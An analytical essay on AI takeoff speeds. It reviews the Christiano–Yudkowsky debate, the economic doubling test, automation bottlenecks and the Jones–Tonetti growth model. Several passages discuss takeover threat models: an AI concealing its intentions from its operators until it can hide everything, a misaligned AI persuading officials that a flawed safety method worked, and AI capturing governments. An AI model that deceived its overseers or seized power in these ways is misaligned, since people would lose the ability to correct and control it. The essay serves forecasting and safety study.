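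Growth rises this much because machines take over most of the work. Until then, cheaper computers help only with the tasks that computers already do. Afterwards, cheaper computing adds workers, so the labour supply can grow at the pace of the computer industry rather than the human population.

Hanson meant his estimates to be conservative, and his fast-growing economy wouldn't settle the doubling test. At 40% a year, output almost quadruples in four years but takes slightly more than two years to double, so it never doubles within one year. His model supports the claim that growth could rise about ninefold when machines replace most workers, but gives much less support to the idea that output would then double in one year without first doubling over four.

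Karnofsky's view is important support for the bottleneck argument because it weakens his own case. He had argued in a series of essays that AI might make this the most important century in history, and he later called the need for full automation the weakest point in the series. He conceded that his conclusions require "extreme levels of automation", in which people could keep only a small, limited set of tasks.

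Karnofsky also saw a problem with the expert surveys he had relied on. They asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Taken literally, that should be enough for an explosion in productivity. But the respondents may have been picturing an AI that matches human intellect and still can't do certain jobs in practice, for instance because people don't instinctively trust it. If so, they were forecasting a technology almost as capable as the one he had in mind, but with far smaller effects.

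Karnofsky still expects his account to hold up under closer study, partly because only a small set of activities would need full automation. He admits that he hasn't described how machines would carry out each of those activities without waiting for people. That makes it more plausible that 99% automation would fall short of the explosive growth some people expect, but it doesn't show that the last 1% would be automated suddenly.

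### Christiano's reply

Christiano's reply is that the last people in a process will be adding only modestly to its output when they leave. This assumes that a poor machine substitute for the last human task will exist before a good one does. The poor substitute may be slower than a person, make more mistakes or cost more, but a firm can use it to do some of the work until a better one arrives.

Suppose machines do everything in a factory except inspect the products. Inspectors can check 100 items a day, so the factory makes 100. Then someone builds a machine that checks 25 a day, and its capacity doubles every year. Together, the people and machines allow the factory to make 125 items a day in the first year, then 150, 200, 300, 500, 900 and 1,700 in the following years. People were the bottleneck at first, but by the seventh year machines do most of the inspecting, so dismissing the inspectors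 would reduce output by only about 6%.

Now suppose that the law requires a person to check every item. The machine improves just as quickly, but the factory still makes 100 items a day for six years. If the law then changes, output can rise sixteenfold at once. The same happens if the machine's mistakes are so harmful, or so hard to detect, that a person has to repeat all its work. Christiano's reply holds only for tasks where a machine can raise output before it replaces people completely.

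Yudkowsky answered that the reply poorly described how horses left transport or how people left the game of Go. He also said that the question had little to do with his own view. Horses and Go are both fair counterexamples to the idea that the human role will shrink gradually. Engineers designed cars to run without any help from horses, even for the last 5% of their power, and cars competed with horse-drawn transport as a complete alternative.

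Christiano told Yudkowsky that even if AI did research entirely alone, it could overtake human researchers when it was roughly as fast as they were. He saw no reason why it would overtake them only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds instead of a year. On his view, an all-machine laboratory would first be worse than a human one, then about equal, then better. He expected AI's output in a field to take about a year to double after first matching people's.

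One weakness of this answer is that software is easy to copy. If the first AI that can do the last human task is also cheap to run, its owners can make millions of copies as fast as they can find computers to run them. If an AI worker costs about $15,000 to build, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, an AI researcher would cost far less than an American researcher earns in a year. Christiano's gradual path is more likely if early versions need so much computing power that they are barely worth using.

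The supply of chips would also slow growth. Shulman reckons that one of Nvidia's H100 chips can do about as much computation as a human brain. Adding 10 million of them to a world with 8 billion people would increase the total computation of brains and chips by little more than 0.1%. The effect of AI would be larger, because it can work day and night and every copy can have the skills of the best human expert. But firms would still have to build an enormous number of chips before AI could do as much work as humanity does.

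### When machines can sustain their own growth

Yudkowsky's more serious objection concerns processes that feed on themselves. He used the example of a nuclear pile, where each neutron releases others. The chain reaction dies out if the multiplication factor is 0.999, but grows until something stops it if the factor is 1.001. A small improvement in AI's ability to improve AI might make a similarly large difference.

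The mathematics of a nuclear pile is almost identical to that of automation. When the multiplication factor *k* is below one, a single neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, which is ten at 0.9 and a thousand at 0.999. So a pile can amplify its input a thousandfold before it can sustain itself, just as a 99.9% automated economy is already a thousand times larger. Yudkowsky is right that crossing one changes the kind of process, but how quickly it then grows depends on how long each generation takes. At 1.001 and one generation a year, growth would be 0.1% a year. A sudden takeoff needs *k* well above one, very short generations, or both.

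People outside such a loop can also slow it down. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's prediction that AI would double the speed of AI research required even journal editors to work faster. Christiano said he meant the field's overall output, given whatever bottlenecks it had. He accepted that his prediction would be wrong if a human gatekeeper kept that output from ever doubling.

Which work people still do also matters. *The Industrial Explosion* describes a stage in which AI does all the thinking and people do physical work under its direction. It estimates that workers would be about twice as productive, organisations three times as well run, and manual workers twice as numerous, which together would raise physical output "about 10X". If physical output grew tenfold at a steady rate over about 13 years or less, it would double every four years or faster. World output includes much besides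 physical goods, but the economy might still pass the doubling test this way while people work in the factories.

### How quickly the last tasks have to go

In the 1/(1 − *p*) formula, output doubles whenever the share of tasks left to people halves. If we ignore other sources of growth, the result of the doubling test therefore depends on whether that share halves within some four-year period before it first halves within one year.

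Suppose automation rises linearly from 0% to 100% of tasks over 30 years. Output grows by 3.4% in the first year, close to the world's present rate. It has doubled by year 15 and quadrupled halfway through year 23. The first four-year doubling runs from year 22 to year 26, as the share of tasks done by machines rises from 73% to 87%. The first one-year doubling begins in year 28, when people still do almost 7% of tasks. This economy passes the test easily, and its growth becomes extreme before people are out of the loop.

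The result is much the same for other lengths of time. On a straight-line path that takes *T* years, output is *T*/*u* times its starting level when *u* years remain. The first one-year doubling always begins two years before the end, when output is *T*/2 times its starting level. If *T* is at least four, output has at least doubled within four years by then. If *T* is three, output has risen by only 50%, so it has not doubled before the one-year doubling begins. Adding ordinary growth of 3% a year lowers the threshold from four years to about 3.7.

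Assuming a straight line is convenient, but it affects the result. If machines instead took over a tenth of the remaining human tasks every year, output would grow at a constant 11% a year. It would double every six and a half years, so neither condition in the test would ever be met.

A long stall can make the test fail. Suppose machines take over 90% of tasks through 60 years of steady progress, then get no further for ten years, during which automation adds nothing to growth. Output is ten times its original level, but it has never doubled within four years. Even in the last four years before the stall, it rose by only 60%. Then someone finds a way to automate the remaining 10% of tasks, and machines take them over within a year. Output doubles in the first six months.

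| Path of automation | Growth of output in the four years before the first one-year doubling | Doubling test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100% in 30 years | 3-fold | passes |
| 0 to 100% in 3 years | 1.5-fold | fails |
| 0 to 90% in 60 years, ten-year stall, last 10% in 1 year | none | fails |
| 0 to 90% in 60 years, ten-year stall, last 10% in 6 years | 3-fold | passes |

The stall alone isn't enough to make fast growth wait. If machines had reached 90% in 36 years or less, output would have doubled within the last four years of the climb, before the stall began. Christiano's prediction would then come true, even though the sudden leap that others expected also happened at the end.

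After a long stall, the four-year threshold applies to the tasks people still do, whether those are 10% of all tasks or 1%. If machines take over these tasks linearly over four years or more, the economy passes the test. If they do it faster, the economy fails unless it had already passed. The case for a late leap therefore requires that automation be slow enough at first that output never doubles in four years, and that the last tasks then be automated almost all at once.

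The remaining human jobs might be automated at about the same time if the same obstacle held them all back. Yudkowsky takes human evolution as evidence that there are ways to "eat whole swaths of domains at once". If the jobs all depend on some general ability that machines lack, such as carrying out a long and unfamiliar project, a single advance could let machines do most of them. A change in the law could also let machines take over many jobs at once, if they were already able to do them.

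The last human tasks would be automated one at a time if each had its own obstacle. Christiano expects computers to take over mental work roughly as engines took over physical work, through many separate inventions fitted to particular jobs. Engines changed the economy even though no machine could make every movement a human body can. Nurses, judges and plumbers may keep their jobs for different reasons and lose them in different decades.

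## The case that AI transforms the world before output moves

In notes he wrote on 14 September 2021 for his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky predicted that world output would stay on trend "up until the world ends abruptly". He thinks regulation, bureaucracy and slow adoption keep output near its usual path even when technology improves quickly. An AI that could build its own molecule-sized machinery would escape those limits, because it wouldn't need permits, employees or customers. Output would leave its trend only once such a system had started to act, and by then people would have lost control. He doesn't expect machines to gradually take over every human job first.

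### Why useful AI might not raise output

Yudkowsky's main evidence is that governments already turn down enormous gains. He argues that if they cared about doubling output, they could open their borders and let people build houses, but they forbid both. He expects them to forbid AI from building houses too. Flawless AI translation would remove one obstacle to trade and to hiring across borders, but the legal obstacles would remain. He also says that regulation accounts for most of the cost of aircraft and medical technology, so better designs would save little.

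He concluded that the economy rewards cleverness only when there is enough of it to get around the authorities. A slightly better version of e-gold, an early digital currency, would have been as illegal as the original, but regulators failed to stop Bitcoin before it became huge. He saw little room for a general AI boom before AI was powerful enough to overthrow governments.

Christiano answered that AI could help people make factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre. Some governments might refuse, but he thought the whole world was unlikely to. Yudkowsky replied that the whole developed world rejects open borders, although nobody coordinated the decision.

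The comparison with immigration is imperfect because a government that refused AI-designed factories would face more pressure to change course, as rival countries became richer and better armed. But one permissive country might not be enough to double world output in four years. If a country with a fifth of world output used AI freely and output elsewhere stayed flat, its own output would have to grow sixfold, or about 57% a year. Regulation elsewhere could therefore prevent a four-year doubling even if AI transformed the country that allowed it.

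Christiano said his main update from the conversation was that Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a very profitable model, even if someone could do so with one that ended the world. This makes Yudkowsky's view hard to test in advance, because ordinary growth and modest AI profits fit many other views equally well. He did accept one partial test. If output grew by 10% in a year, clearly because of ubiquitous AI rather than a rebound from a pandemic, he would say that it looked like the beginning of Christiano's scenario, although his own model didn't rule it out.

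### Why stronger AI might come before weaker AI spreads

Some abilities matter only once they are nearly complete. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It would still expect them to catch it, so it would do nothing suspicious. A slightly better AI that could hide everything would act, so a gradual improvement in ability would produce a sudden change in behaviour. Careful developers might also hold back if their system could produce impressive designs but couldn't yet protect the world from other AIs, because demonstrating it would attract unwelcome attention.

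Yudkowsky also expects laboratory prototypes to be far ahead of anything on sale. He argues that for Christiano to be right, someone has to build an AI that is general enough to double the world economy but can't quickly lead to something much stronger. He allows a year for firms everywhere to adopt it and four more for output to double. Throughout those five years, its developer and every competitor would have to be unable to build an AI capable of ending the world, and he sees no reason to expect such a long gap.

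Christiano's argument for continuity assumes that heavy investment would close gaps like this, because competitors would already have tried the profitable approaches. Yudkowsky thinks investors can spend a great deal on a field and still miss the approach that matters. The Wright brothers' aircraft cost a tiny fraction of what the world spent on developing transport, and the first nuclear reactor cost a similarly small fraction of what was spent on military research. Someone might spend $1 billion on the crucial kind of AI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it, even if the rest of the industry is spending trillions.

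Christiano replied that if the final system could improve itself to an extreme level within a day, an earlier one, built years before, could have done so within a month and would have started the takeoff itself. This makes the most sudden scenarios less likely, but a month-long takeoff still leaves no time for a four-year doubling. To support such a doubling, the same reasoning must also apply to systems that take years to transform the economy, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone would build and widely deploy those first.

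AI companies might also prioritize research over the wider economy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the *AI 2027* forecast, said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that companies plan to automate AI research first so that they can go faster. According to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez's summary, he expects superintelligent AI to be limited at first by its inability to affect the physical world. It would then pour resources into robotics and create a robot economy within months, partly by converting car factories. In that scenario, AI does some of its most important work inside a few laboratories, and most of the growth in physical output comes after superintelligence.

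### What Christiano conceded about human gatekeepers

When Yudkowsky asked about human gatekeepers in Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano described an exception to his view. He thinks a hard takeoff is very likely if people hold off on using AI in AI research for reasons other than its abilities and later change their minds.

As in the factory where the law required human inspectors, the danger is that AI keeps improving while a rule keeps it out of research, so research speeds up suddenly when the rule changes.

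This concession covers much less than Yudkowsky's whole view. It applies to barriers around AI research, and it requires people to lift them, whereas the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario acts without permission. If regulators instead keep AI out of hospitals and building sites while laboratories use it freely, research can speed up gradually, as Christiano expects, while output stays close to its trend.

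### Kokotajlo's point of no return

Kokotajlo had already argued in December 2020, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, that forecasters were wrong to focus on GDP. He cared most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This could be an extended period rather than a single day, and it could come long before an AI visibly takes over. He thought there was a good chance it would come years before growth accelerated noticeably, to about 9% a year or more.

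Faster growth and the loss of human control would both be effects of better AI, but they might require different abilities and take different amounts of time once those abilities exist. Suppose AI that could speed up the economy appears in 2030 and takes four years to spread, while AI that could capture a government appears in 2032 and needs only one year to do it. People would then lose control in 2033, a year before growth accelerates, even though the economically useful AI came first.

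Kokotajlo gives several reasons why political or military power might come sooner:

- **Cost:** An AI that costs $1 million a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it might be worth the money as the power behind a political faction.
- **Speed:** Accelerating the economy could mean designing new products, testing them and building factories, whereas Cortés took only two years to conquer Mexico.
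- **Weak opposition:** A misaligned AI might only have to persuade officials that a flawed safety method had worked and that its critics were paranoid.
- **Secrecy:** Rival superpowers might keep their best AI for themselves instead of selling it.

He adds that people could cause the same loss with weaker AI. A company or government that dismissed the risks could use AI to win the argument, or persuasion tools could damage public reasoning so badly that safety problems became much harder to solve.

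Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. This is good evidence that power can change hands without a boom in world output, but the conquests took about two centuries, so they offer little guidance on a transition that might last a few years. Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on the analogy and later said he took seriously an objection Christiano had raised to it.

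Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first. He told Kokotajlo that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than past ones, so firms could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. This is plausible for software that firms can install overnight, but less so for anything that needs a new factory or a clinical trial.

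Christiano's prediction about doubling times could also come true after people have lost control. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government helps build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI neutralises its opponents, but its cost, a shortage of computing power and the remaining restrictions keep it from transforming the economy quickly. Output therefore doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year, which counts as a slow takeoff, but the boom comes too late to serve as a warning.

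### How the arrival date changes the odds

After the debate appeared in November 2021, Kokotajlo put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70% in the intuitive sense and about 85% by the doubling test. He reasoned that if human-level AI arrived in 2030, Christiano's view implied that the economy would double between 2025 and 2028 and again in 2029. Growth should then probably have been accelerating already when he wrote, but it wasn't. Christiano mostly took this as evidence against an arrival within ten years, while Kokotajlo mostly took it as evidence against a slow takeoff.

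He evidently also wrote a later comment, soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, saying that recent progress had made a fast takeoff look "more and more likely". If superintelligence was only a few years away, weaker AI would have little time to spread through the economy and double it.

Christiano and Yudkowsky largely agree about what an early arrival would imply. Christiano told Yudkowsky that if AI could enclose the sun in machinery by 2025, important assumptions behind his prediction would have failed and he wouldn't trust it much. As of late 2026, an early takeoff would leave little time for the economy to pass the test. If the first one-year doubling began in January 2030, growth would have to average about 25% a year from 2027 to 2029. A takeoff in the 2040s would leave far more time.

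### Bensinger's conditions and whether they are independent

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained why Yudkowsky would put the chance of passing the test far below 30%. A one-word reply, evidently from Yudkowsky, was "Affirmed". Bensinger's first two conditions are the two doublings in the test itself. He then listed what the four-year doubling would require:

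- Developers can build AI capable of doubling the economy before the world ends.
- That AI doesn't lead to superintelligence in under four years.
- Superintelligence doesn't arrive by some other route during those years.
- Researchers choose to develop this intermediate kind of AI.
- People use it to pursue a wide variety of large economic gains.
- Regulation allows them to.

If each of these six conditions had an 80% chance and were independent of the others, the chance of all six holding would be only 26%. But they aren't independent. AI that could double the economy would be worth a fortune, which gives researchers a reason to develop it, firms a reason to use it and governments a reason to permit it. Slow progress towards superintelligence would also make several of the conditions more likely.

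Suppose we are equally likely to live in a gradual world, where each condition has a 95% chance of holding, or an abrupt one, where each has a 65% chance. Each condition still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all six hold rises to about 41%. Christiano in effect argues that we probably live in the gradual world, and listing more conditions doesn't rebut that argument.

Some of the conditions conflict, though. A more capable intermediate AI can double the economy more easily, but it can also do more to help build superintelligence within four years. This conflict is the best part of Bensinger's case because more investment or friendlier regulation doesn't remove it.

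Almost any outcome can look unlikely when it is split into separate conditions. A fast takeoff, for example, requires firms to miss or fail to collect huge profits from weaker AI for years, and a later system to overcome whatever held its predecessors back. Bensinger's list is more useful for identifying where people disagree than for calculating a probability.

### Why measured output might miss the change

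Even if AI transformed everyday life first, the output figures might not show it clearly. Statisticians use prices to add up different goods, so a good that becomes very cheap can lose most of its weight in the total. John Wentworth's *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021) argues that real growth therefore "mostly tracks production of goods which aren't revolutionized".

Suppose an economy spends half its income on software and half on housing, and AI cuts the price of software by a factor of either 10 or 10,000. Total income and the price of housing stay the same. If people want software and housing in fixed proportions, a basket that used to cost $100 now costs $55 in the first case and almost exactly $50 in the second, so measured output grows by a factor of 1.82 or 2. Software is a thousand times cheaper in the second case than in the first, but measured output is only 10% higher.

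The result changes if people keep spending half their income on each good. They then buy 10 or 10,000 times as much software and the same amount of housing, and the growth of output depends on which prices statisticians use:

| Prices used to value output | Software 10 times cheaper | Software 10,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 5.5 times | about 5,000 times |
| New prices | 1.82 times | 2 times |
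| A chained index, which averages the two | 3.16 times | 100 times |

The United States uses a chained index, which updates its prices regularly. Wentworth's claim is therefore too strong for goods that people buy far more of as they get cheaper. It is much more accurate when spending moves away from the cheap good, as in the fixed-proportions case. In that case, even free software could at most double output, however much it changed warfare or politics.

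One defence of the standard method is that a low price reflects how little people would gain from one more unit. If they already have all the software they can use, making it cheaper doesn't help them much. Price is a reasonable way to value a small addition, but it can badly understate what people would lose if all software disappeared.

New goods cause a deeper problem, because no single number can describe both the quantity of old goods and the arrival of new ones. On an Epoch AI podcast, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell imagined an economy whose only product is horses. More horses make people better off, but perhaps never as well off as a middle-class American today. Yet any ordinary index doubles when the number of horses doubles, so with enough horses it would rank this economy above modern America.

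Measured growth even depends on the order of events. Trammell describes two economies that are identical in 1950 and identical again in 2025, but in one the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Their measured growth can differ because a good adds more to growth if its output expands while people are spending a lot on it. In theory the difference can be any size, unless everyone has the same unchanging tastes and divides their spending the same way whether rich or poor.

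Adopting a major technology can also lower measured productivity at first. Steam engines, electric motors and computers all required costly reorganisation. If a firm moves 10 of its 100 workers from making products to redesigning the business around AI, its output falls by about a tenth, and the statistics largely omit the know-how it gains. Physical investment raises measured output, because chips and data centres count as output as soon as firms build them. Christiano thought steel production would probably stay about level during a boom in computer production, because converting existing factories is expensive and the new capacity would go into computers.

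Other economic indicators may also lag. The economist William Nordhaus proposed looking for signs of an approaching economic singularity, such as a rising share of income going to the owners of capital. Trammell updated the figures and found them as flat as before. He compares the method to forecasting the weather by looking out of the window, and he thinks it would lag most if AI rapidly improved its own software before affecting the wider economy. A better early sign might be the share of semiconductor revenue that goes to labour across the whole supply chain. It has stayed at about half, though the data come out only every five years.

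### Output as a rough gauge of power and wealth

In "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano called output a good barometer for other transformative effects, including large military advantages, though he knew it wasn't what mattered most. Armies, laboratories and data centres all need resources, and output roughly measures a society's resources. If one of two equal countries grew by 50% a year and the other by 3%, the first would have about three times the second's output after three years. Its rivals could hardly ignore a gap that large, even if the exact figure was wrong.

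Another advantage of output is that governments already publish it. Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return: whether smaller failures give warning, whether AI systems are diverse, whether people are alarmed, whether many projects share the lead and whether the world has already become strange. These conditions are closer to what he cares about, but he admits that his definition lacks precise criteria, so two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether the takeoff was slow. The doubling test is precise but somewhat arbitrary. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen sees no reason to think separately about worlds that pass it and worlds that don't.

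World output is a worse measure of power than national output, because power depends on how output is divided among countries. Suppose a country that now produces 2% of the world's output increased its production more than fivefold while nothing changed elsewhere. It could then reach 10% of the total, but world output would rise by only about 9%, no more than it now grows in three years. The country's own statistics would show the boom long before world output came close to doubling.

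## The case that human bottlenecks keep the acceleration slow

Many economists who study long-run growth accept that AI may eventually do most work, but they think the tasks left to people will hold output back for decades before then. They therefore expect neither an early boom nor a sudden leap. Jones and Tonetti have worked out this position in detail, using a model of automation that they fitted to American data going back to 1950 and ran forward to see how quickly growth would rise. The numbers below come from the March 2026 draft of their paper, except where a later version has changed them.

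### A model in which every task is essential

In the model, output depends on a fixed set of tasks, and people or machines can do each one:

output = *Z* × (the sum over all tasks of *Y*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

*Y* = machine productivity × machines + human productivity × workers

Here *Y* is the output of a single task, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and *Z* covers everything else that makes the economy more productive. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, so every task is essential. Inventions add new ways of doing existing tasks rather than new tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

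If machines improve gradually, a firm switches a task to them when a machine costs the same as the worker, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have.

If firms behave this way, output can't jump when the last people leave a process. It can jump only if something, like the inspection law in the earlier factory example, keeps people there long after machines have become better at the work.

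Some of the evidence for a low σ comes from research on how easily firms replace workers with machines overall. Most estimates are below one, and a review of them arrived at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as an upper limit on σ, because they include the flexibility firms gain by changing which tasks machines do. Spending on computers also suggests a low value. Computers' share of American business income rose to about 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though firms now own vastly more computing power. If computing could easily replace other tasks, its share should have risen as it got cheaper.

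### What freezing automation in 1950 would have cost

To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each one machines did at different dates. By its estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

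Jones and Tonetti combined these estimates with official data on productivity, meaning output per combined unit of labour and capital. They assumed that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. On that basis, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

They then imagined that firms had stopped automating in 1950. In this scenario, machines still improve as quickly as they really did, but only at the tasks they already performed. At least 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 disappears. The machines' tasks become so cheap that capital's share of income in 2023 is almost zero instead of 42%.

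This supports the bottleneck view, because better machines did little for growth unless firms also used them for more tasks. But it also implies that faster automation would have meant faster growth, so the past 75 years don't show that growth must stay near 2% if machines start taking over tasks faster.

The 87% figure is also sensitive to σ, falling to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rising to 134% if σ is 0.5. At 134%, productivity would have fallen without further automation. The ChatGPT estimates matter even more. If the true automation rate was half of what ChatGPT reported, the machines' minimum lead shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case, but the minimum loss under their formula would be only about 3%. In the January 2026 version, they called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. That version put the machines'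 lead at 5 points or more and estimated that essentially all the growth would have been lost.

### What unlimited software would be worth

The model also gives a simple way to calculate how much output would rise if machines could do some tasks without limit. Suppose those tasks now account for a share *s* of all costs. In this model, *s* is also their share of the sum in the output formula. Because σ is below one, the exponent inside the sum is negative, so a task's term shrinks to zero as its output grows without limit. The sum falls to 1 − *s* of its old value. Raising that to the power σ/(σ − 1) gives the factor by which total output rises:

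(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy. Unlimited software would raise output by 2% if σ is 0.5, and by a little under 1% if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all the work a person could do remotely at a computer, which they take to be half of all labour and a third of the economy. Unlimited amounts of this work would raise output by just under 19% if σ is 0.3, though they report the figure as 18%.

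| Share of costs that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

In the published version of Jones's essay, as Conversable Economist reports it, output rises by 19% when AI replaces half of all economic inputs, which matches σ = 0.2. Output would double if σ were 0.5, and no one has measured σ precisely enough to rule out either value.

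These gains are small partly because the formula assumes unlimited remote work but no change in the output of any other task, as if the people who used to do remote work then did nothing. In reality, many of them would look for other jobs, and firms would buy more machines for tasks that machines already did.

Suppose machines take over half of all human work, σ is 0.3, and a third of income goes to capital at the start. If the displaced workers are as good at the remaining tasks as the people already doing them, the same equations give much larger gains:

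| What adjusts | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 1.19 times |
| Displaced workers move to the remaining human tasks | 1.48 times |
| Workers move, and the stock of other machines grows in step with output | 2.69 times |

The last row uses the formula (1/(1 − *p*))^(1/(1 − σ)), where *p* is the share of human work that machines take over. Setting σ to zero gives the 1/(1 − *p*) formula used earlier. A 2.69-fold rise is about 1.4 doublings, so if it happened at a steady rate in less than about six years, the economy would double within four years. The 18% figure is therefore a poor guide to the effect of automating all computer work once people and investment had time to adjust, although retraining half the workforce could take much longer than six years.

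### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti's simulations do let workers move. They also add research, which takes a fixed share of output and produces ideas that improve machines much faster than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. In both simulations, people improve at their tasks by only 0.5% a year. The growth rates are for output per person, and population growth adds another 1% a year to the growth of total output.

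In one simulation, past patterns continue, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are just 13% richer than they would have been without the acceleration.

In the other scenario, the whole economy improves the way the computer industry has, and the machines' lead is 9.5 points a year. Growth begins at 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, when people are about 2.4 times as rich as they would be on the old trend. Newer slides by Jones, from May 2026, show a faster version in which growth starts at 4.7%, rises to 7.3% and reaches 13% in 2040. The dates are illustrative, because the American economy didn't start to behave like the computer industry in 2020.

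We can't infer from past data whether machines will eventually be able to do every task, so each simulation has three endings. Under full automation, machines take over the last task at a finite date. Under nearly full automation, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Under incomplete automation, people keep 3% of tasks forever. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may still do for decades include calming a patient with dementia during a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

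If past patterns continue, the scenarios of full, nearly full and incomplete automation are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Growth then explodes under full automation. Under nearly full automation, it climbs towards 19% a year over a very long time, and under incomplete automation it eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If the whole economy improves like computing, income becomes infinite before 2060 under both full and nearly full automation, but not if some tasks permanently require people.

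The 19% figure is extremely sensitive to Φ, Jones and Tonetti's measure of how strongly growth feeds on itself, which is 0.95 based on past patterns. When Φ is below one, long-run growth per person is Φ × *n*/(1 − Φ), where *n* is population growth. With *n* at 1%, a Φ of 0.90 gives 9% a year, 0.95 gives 19% and 0.99 gives 99%. If Φ is one or more, growth explodes. Nobody can estimate Φ that precisely from 75 years of data, so the simulation is much more informative about this century than about the distant future.

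### Which of these paths pass the doubling test

Any path to infinite income includes a one-year doubling, so the question is whether a four-year doubling comes first. The one-year doubling can come first only if the growth rate more than quadruples each time output doubles. In a simplified version of the model, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power Φ − 1, so this requires Φ to be above 3.

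In the computing simulation, Φ is about 2.06, so the growth rate roughly doubles each time output doubles. The doubling before the first one-year doubling would take about two years, and the economy would easily pass the test. This is only a rough check, because the simplified version reaches infinite income after 23 years, while the full simulation takes almost 40. But the error would have to be very large to change the result.

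| Simulation | Ending | Growth per person | Doubling test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past patterns | Full automation | explodes more than 75 years from now | passes |
| Past patterns | Nearly full | climbs towards 19% a year | undecided: four-year doublings, but none in one year |
| Past patterns | Incomplete | falls to about 0.5% a year | undecided |
| Like computing | Full automation | explodes before 2060 | passes |
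| Like computing | Nearly full | explodes before 2060 | passes |
| Like computing | Incomplete | surges, then falls to about 0.5% a year | most likely undecided |

Incomplete automation could still make people far richer. People now do 19% of tasks, by ChatGPT's estimate. If machines took over all but 3%, the model's equations would allow output per person to reach about 18 times its 2023 level, even if people's abilities didn't improve. The economy might double in four years as it grew toward that limit, but it would probably be too close to the limit to double in one year.

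None of the six paths produces the late leap that Yudkowsky and others expect. Bottlenecks in this model either delay a slow takeoff or prevent a one-year doubling altogether. However, Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks form a smooth sequence, each slightly harder to automate than the last. Their model has no large group of tasks that are all held up by one obstacle and then automated together. Such a group made the economy fail the test in the earlier example of a long stall. The result therefore doesn't rule out a late leap.

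In the model, when capital keeps pace with output, each 1% of the remaining human tasks that machines take over adds about 1.4% to output. Population growth and people's own improvement add another 1.5% a year. Output then doubles in four years if machines take over about a tenth of the remaining tasks every year, and in one year if they take over nearly 40%. A four-year doubling would therefore need automation about six times as fast as the past rate of 1.7% a year, or two and a half times as fast as the computer industry's rate of about 4%.

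All these results are for the United States. World output would double on the same schedule only if other countries automated at a similar pace.

### The wider sceptical case

Sceptics who don't rely on this model usually start from the history of American growth. Income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, through electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. Jones offers a pessimistic reading, in which great inventions only kept growth from slowing and AI will be the next to do so. Some forecasts for the coming decade are also low. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel get 0.7 using much the same method.

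In *The Great Inflection*, Clancy and Besiroglu debated in spring 2023 what would happen if AI could do most or all of the work people do. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, sustained for a decade or more. Besiroglu, who co-wrote the estimates of AI workers' costs described earlier, put the chance of this at 65%, while Clancy, an economist, put it at 10–20%. These aren't odds on the doubling test, because the threshold is about 20% growth a year, which doubles output in just under four years but never within a single year.

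Clancy argues that gradually automating invention may not accelerate growth. Suppose inventing something requires many different tasks, and machines take over 1% of them each year. The people who did those tasks can help with the rest, which speeds up invention by 1%. But if inventions also become 1% harder to find each year, the two effects cancel and the growth rate stays the same. Growth accelerates only if automation becomes much faster or machines take over all the tasks.

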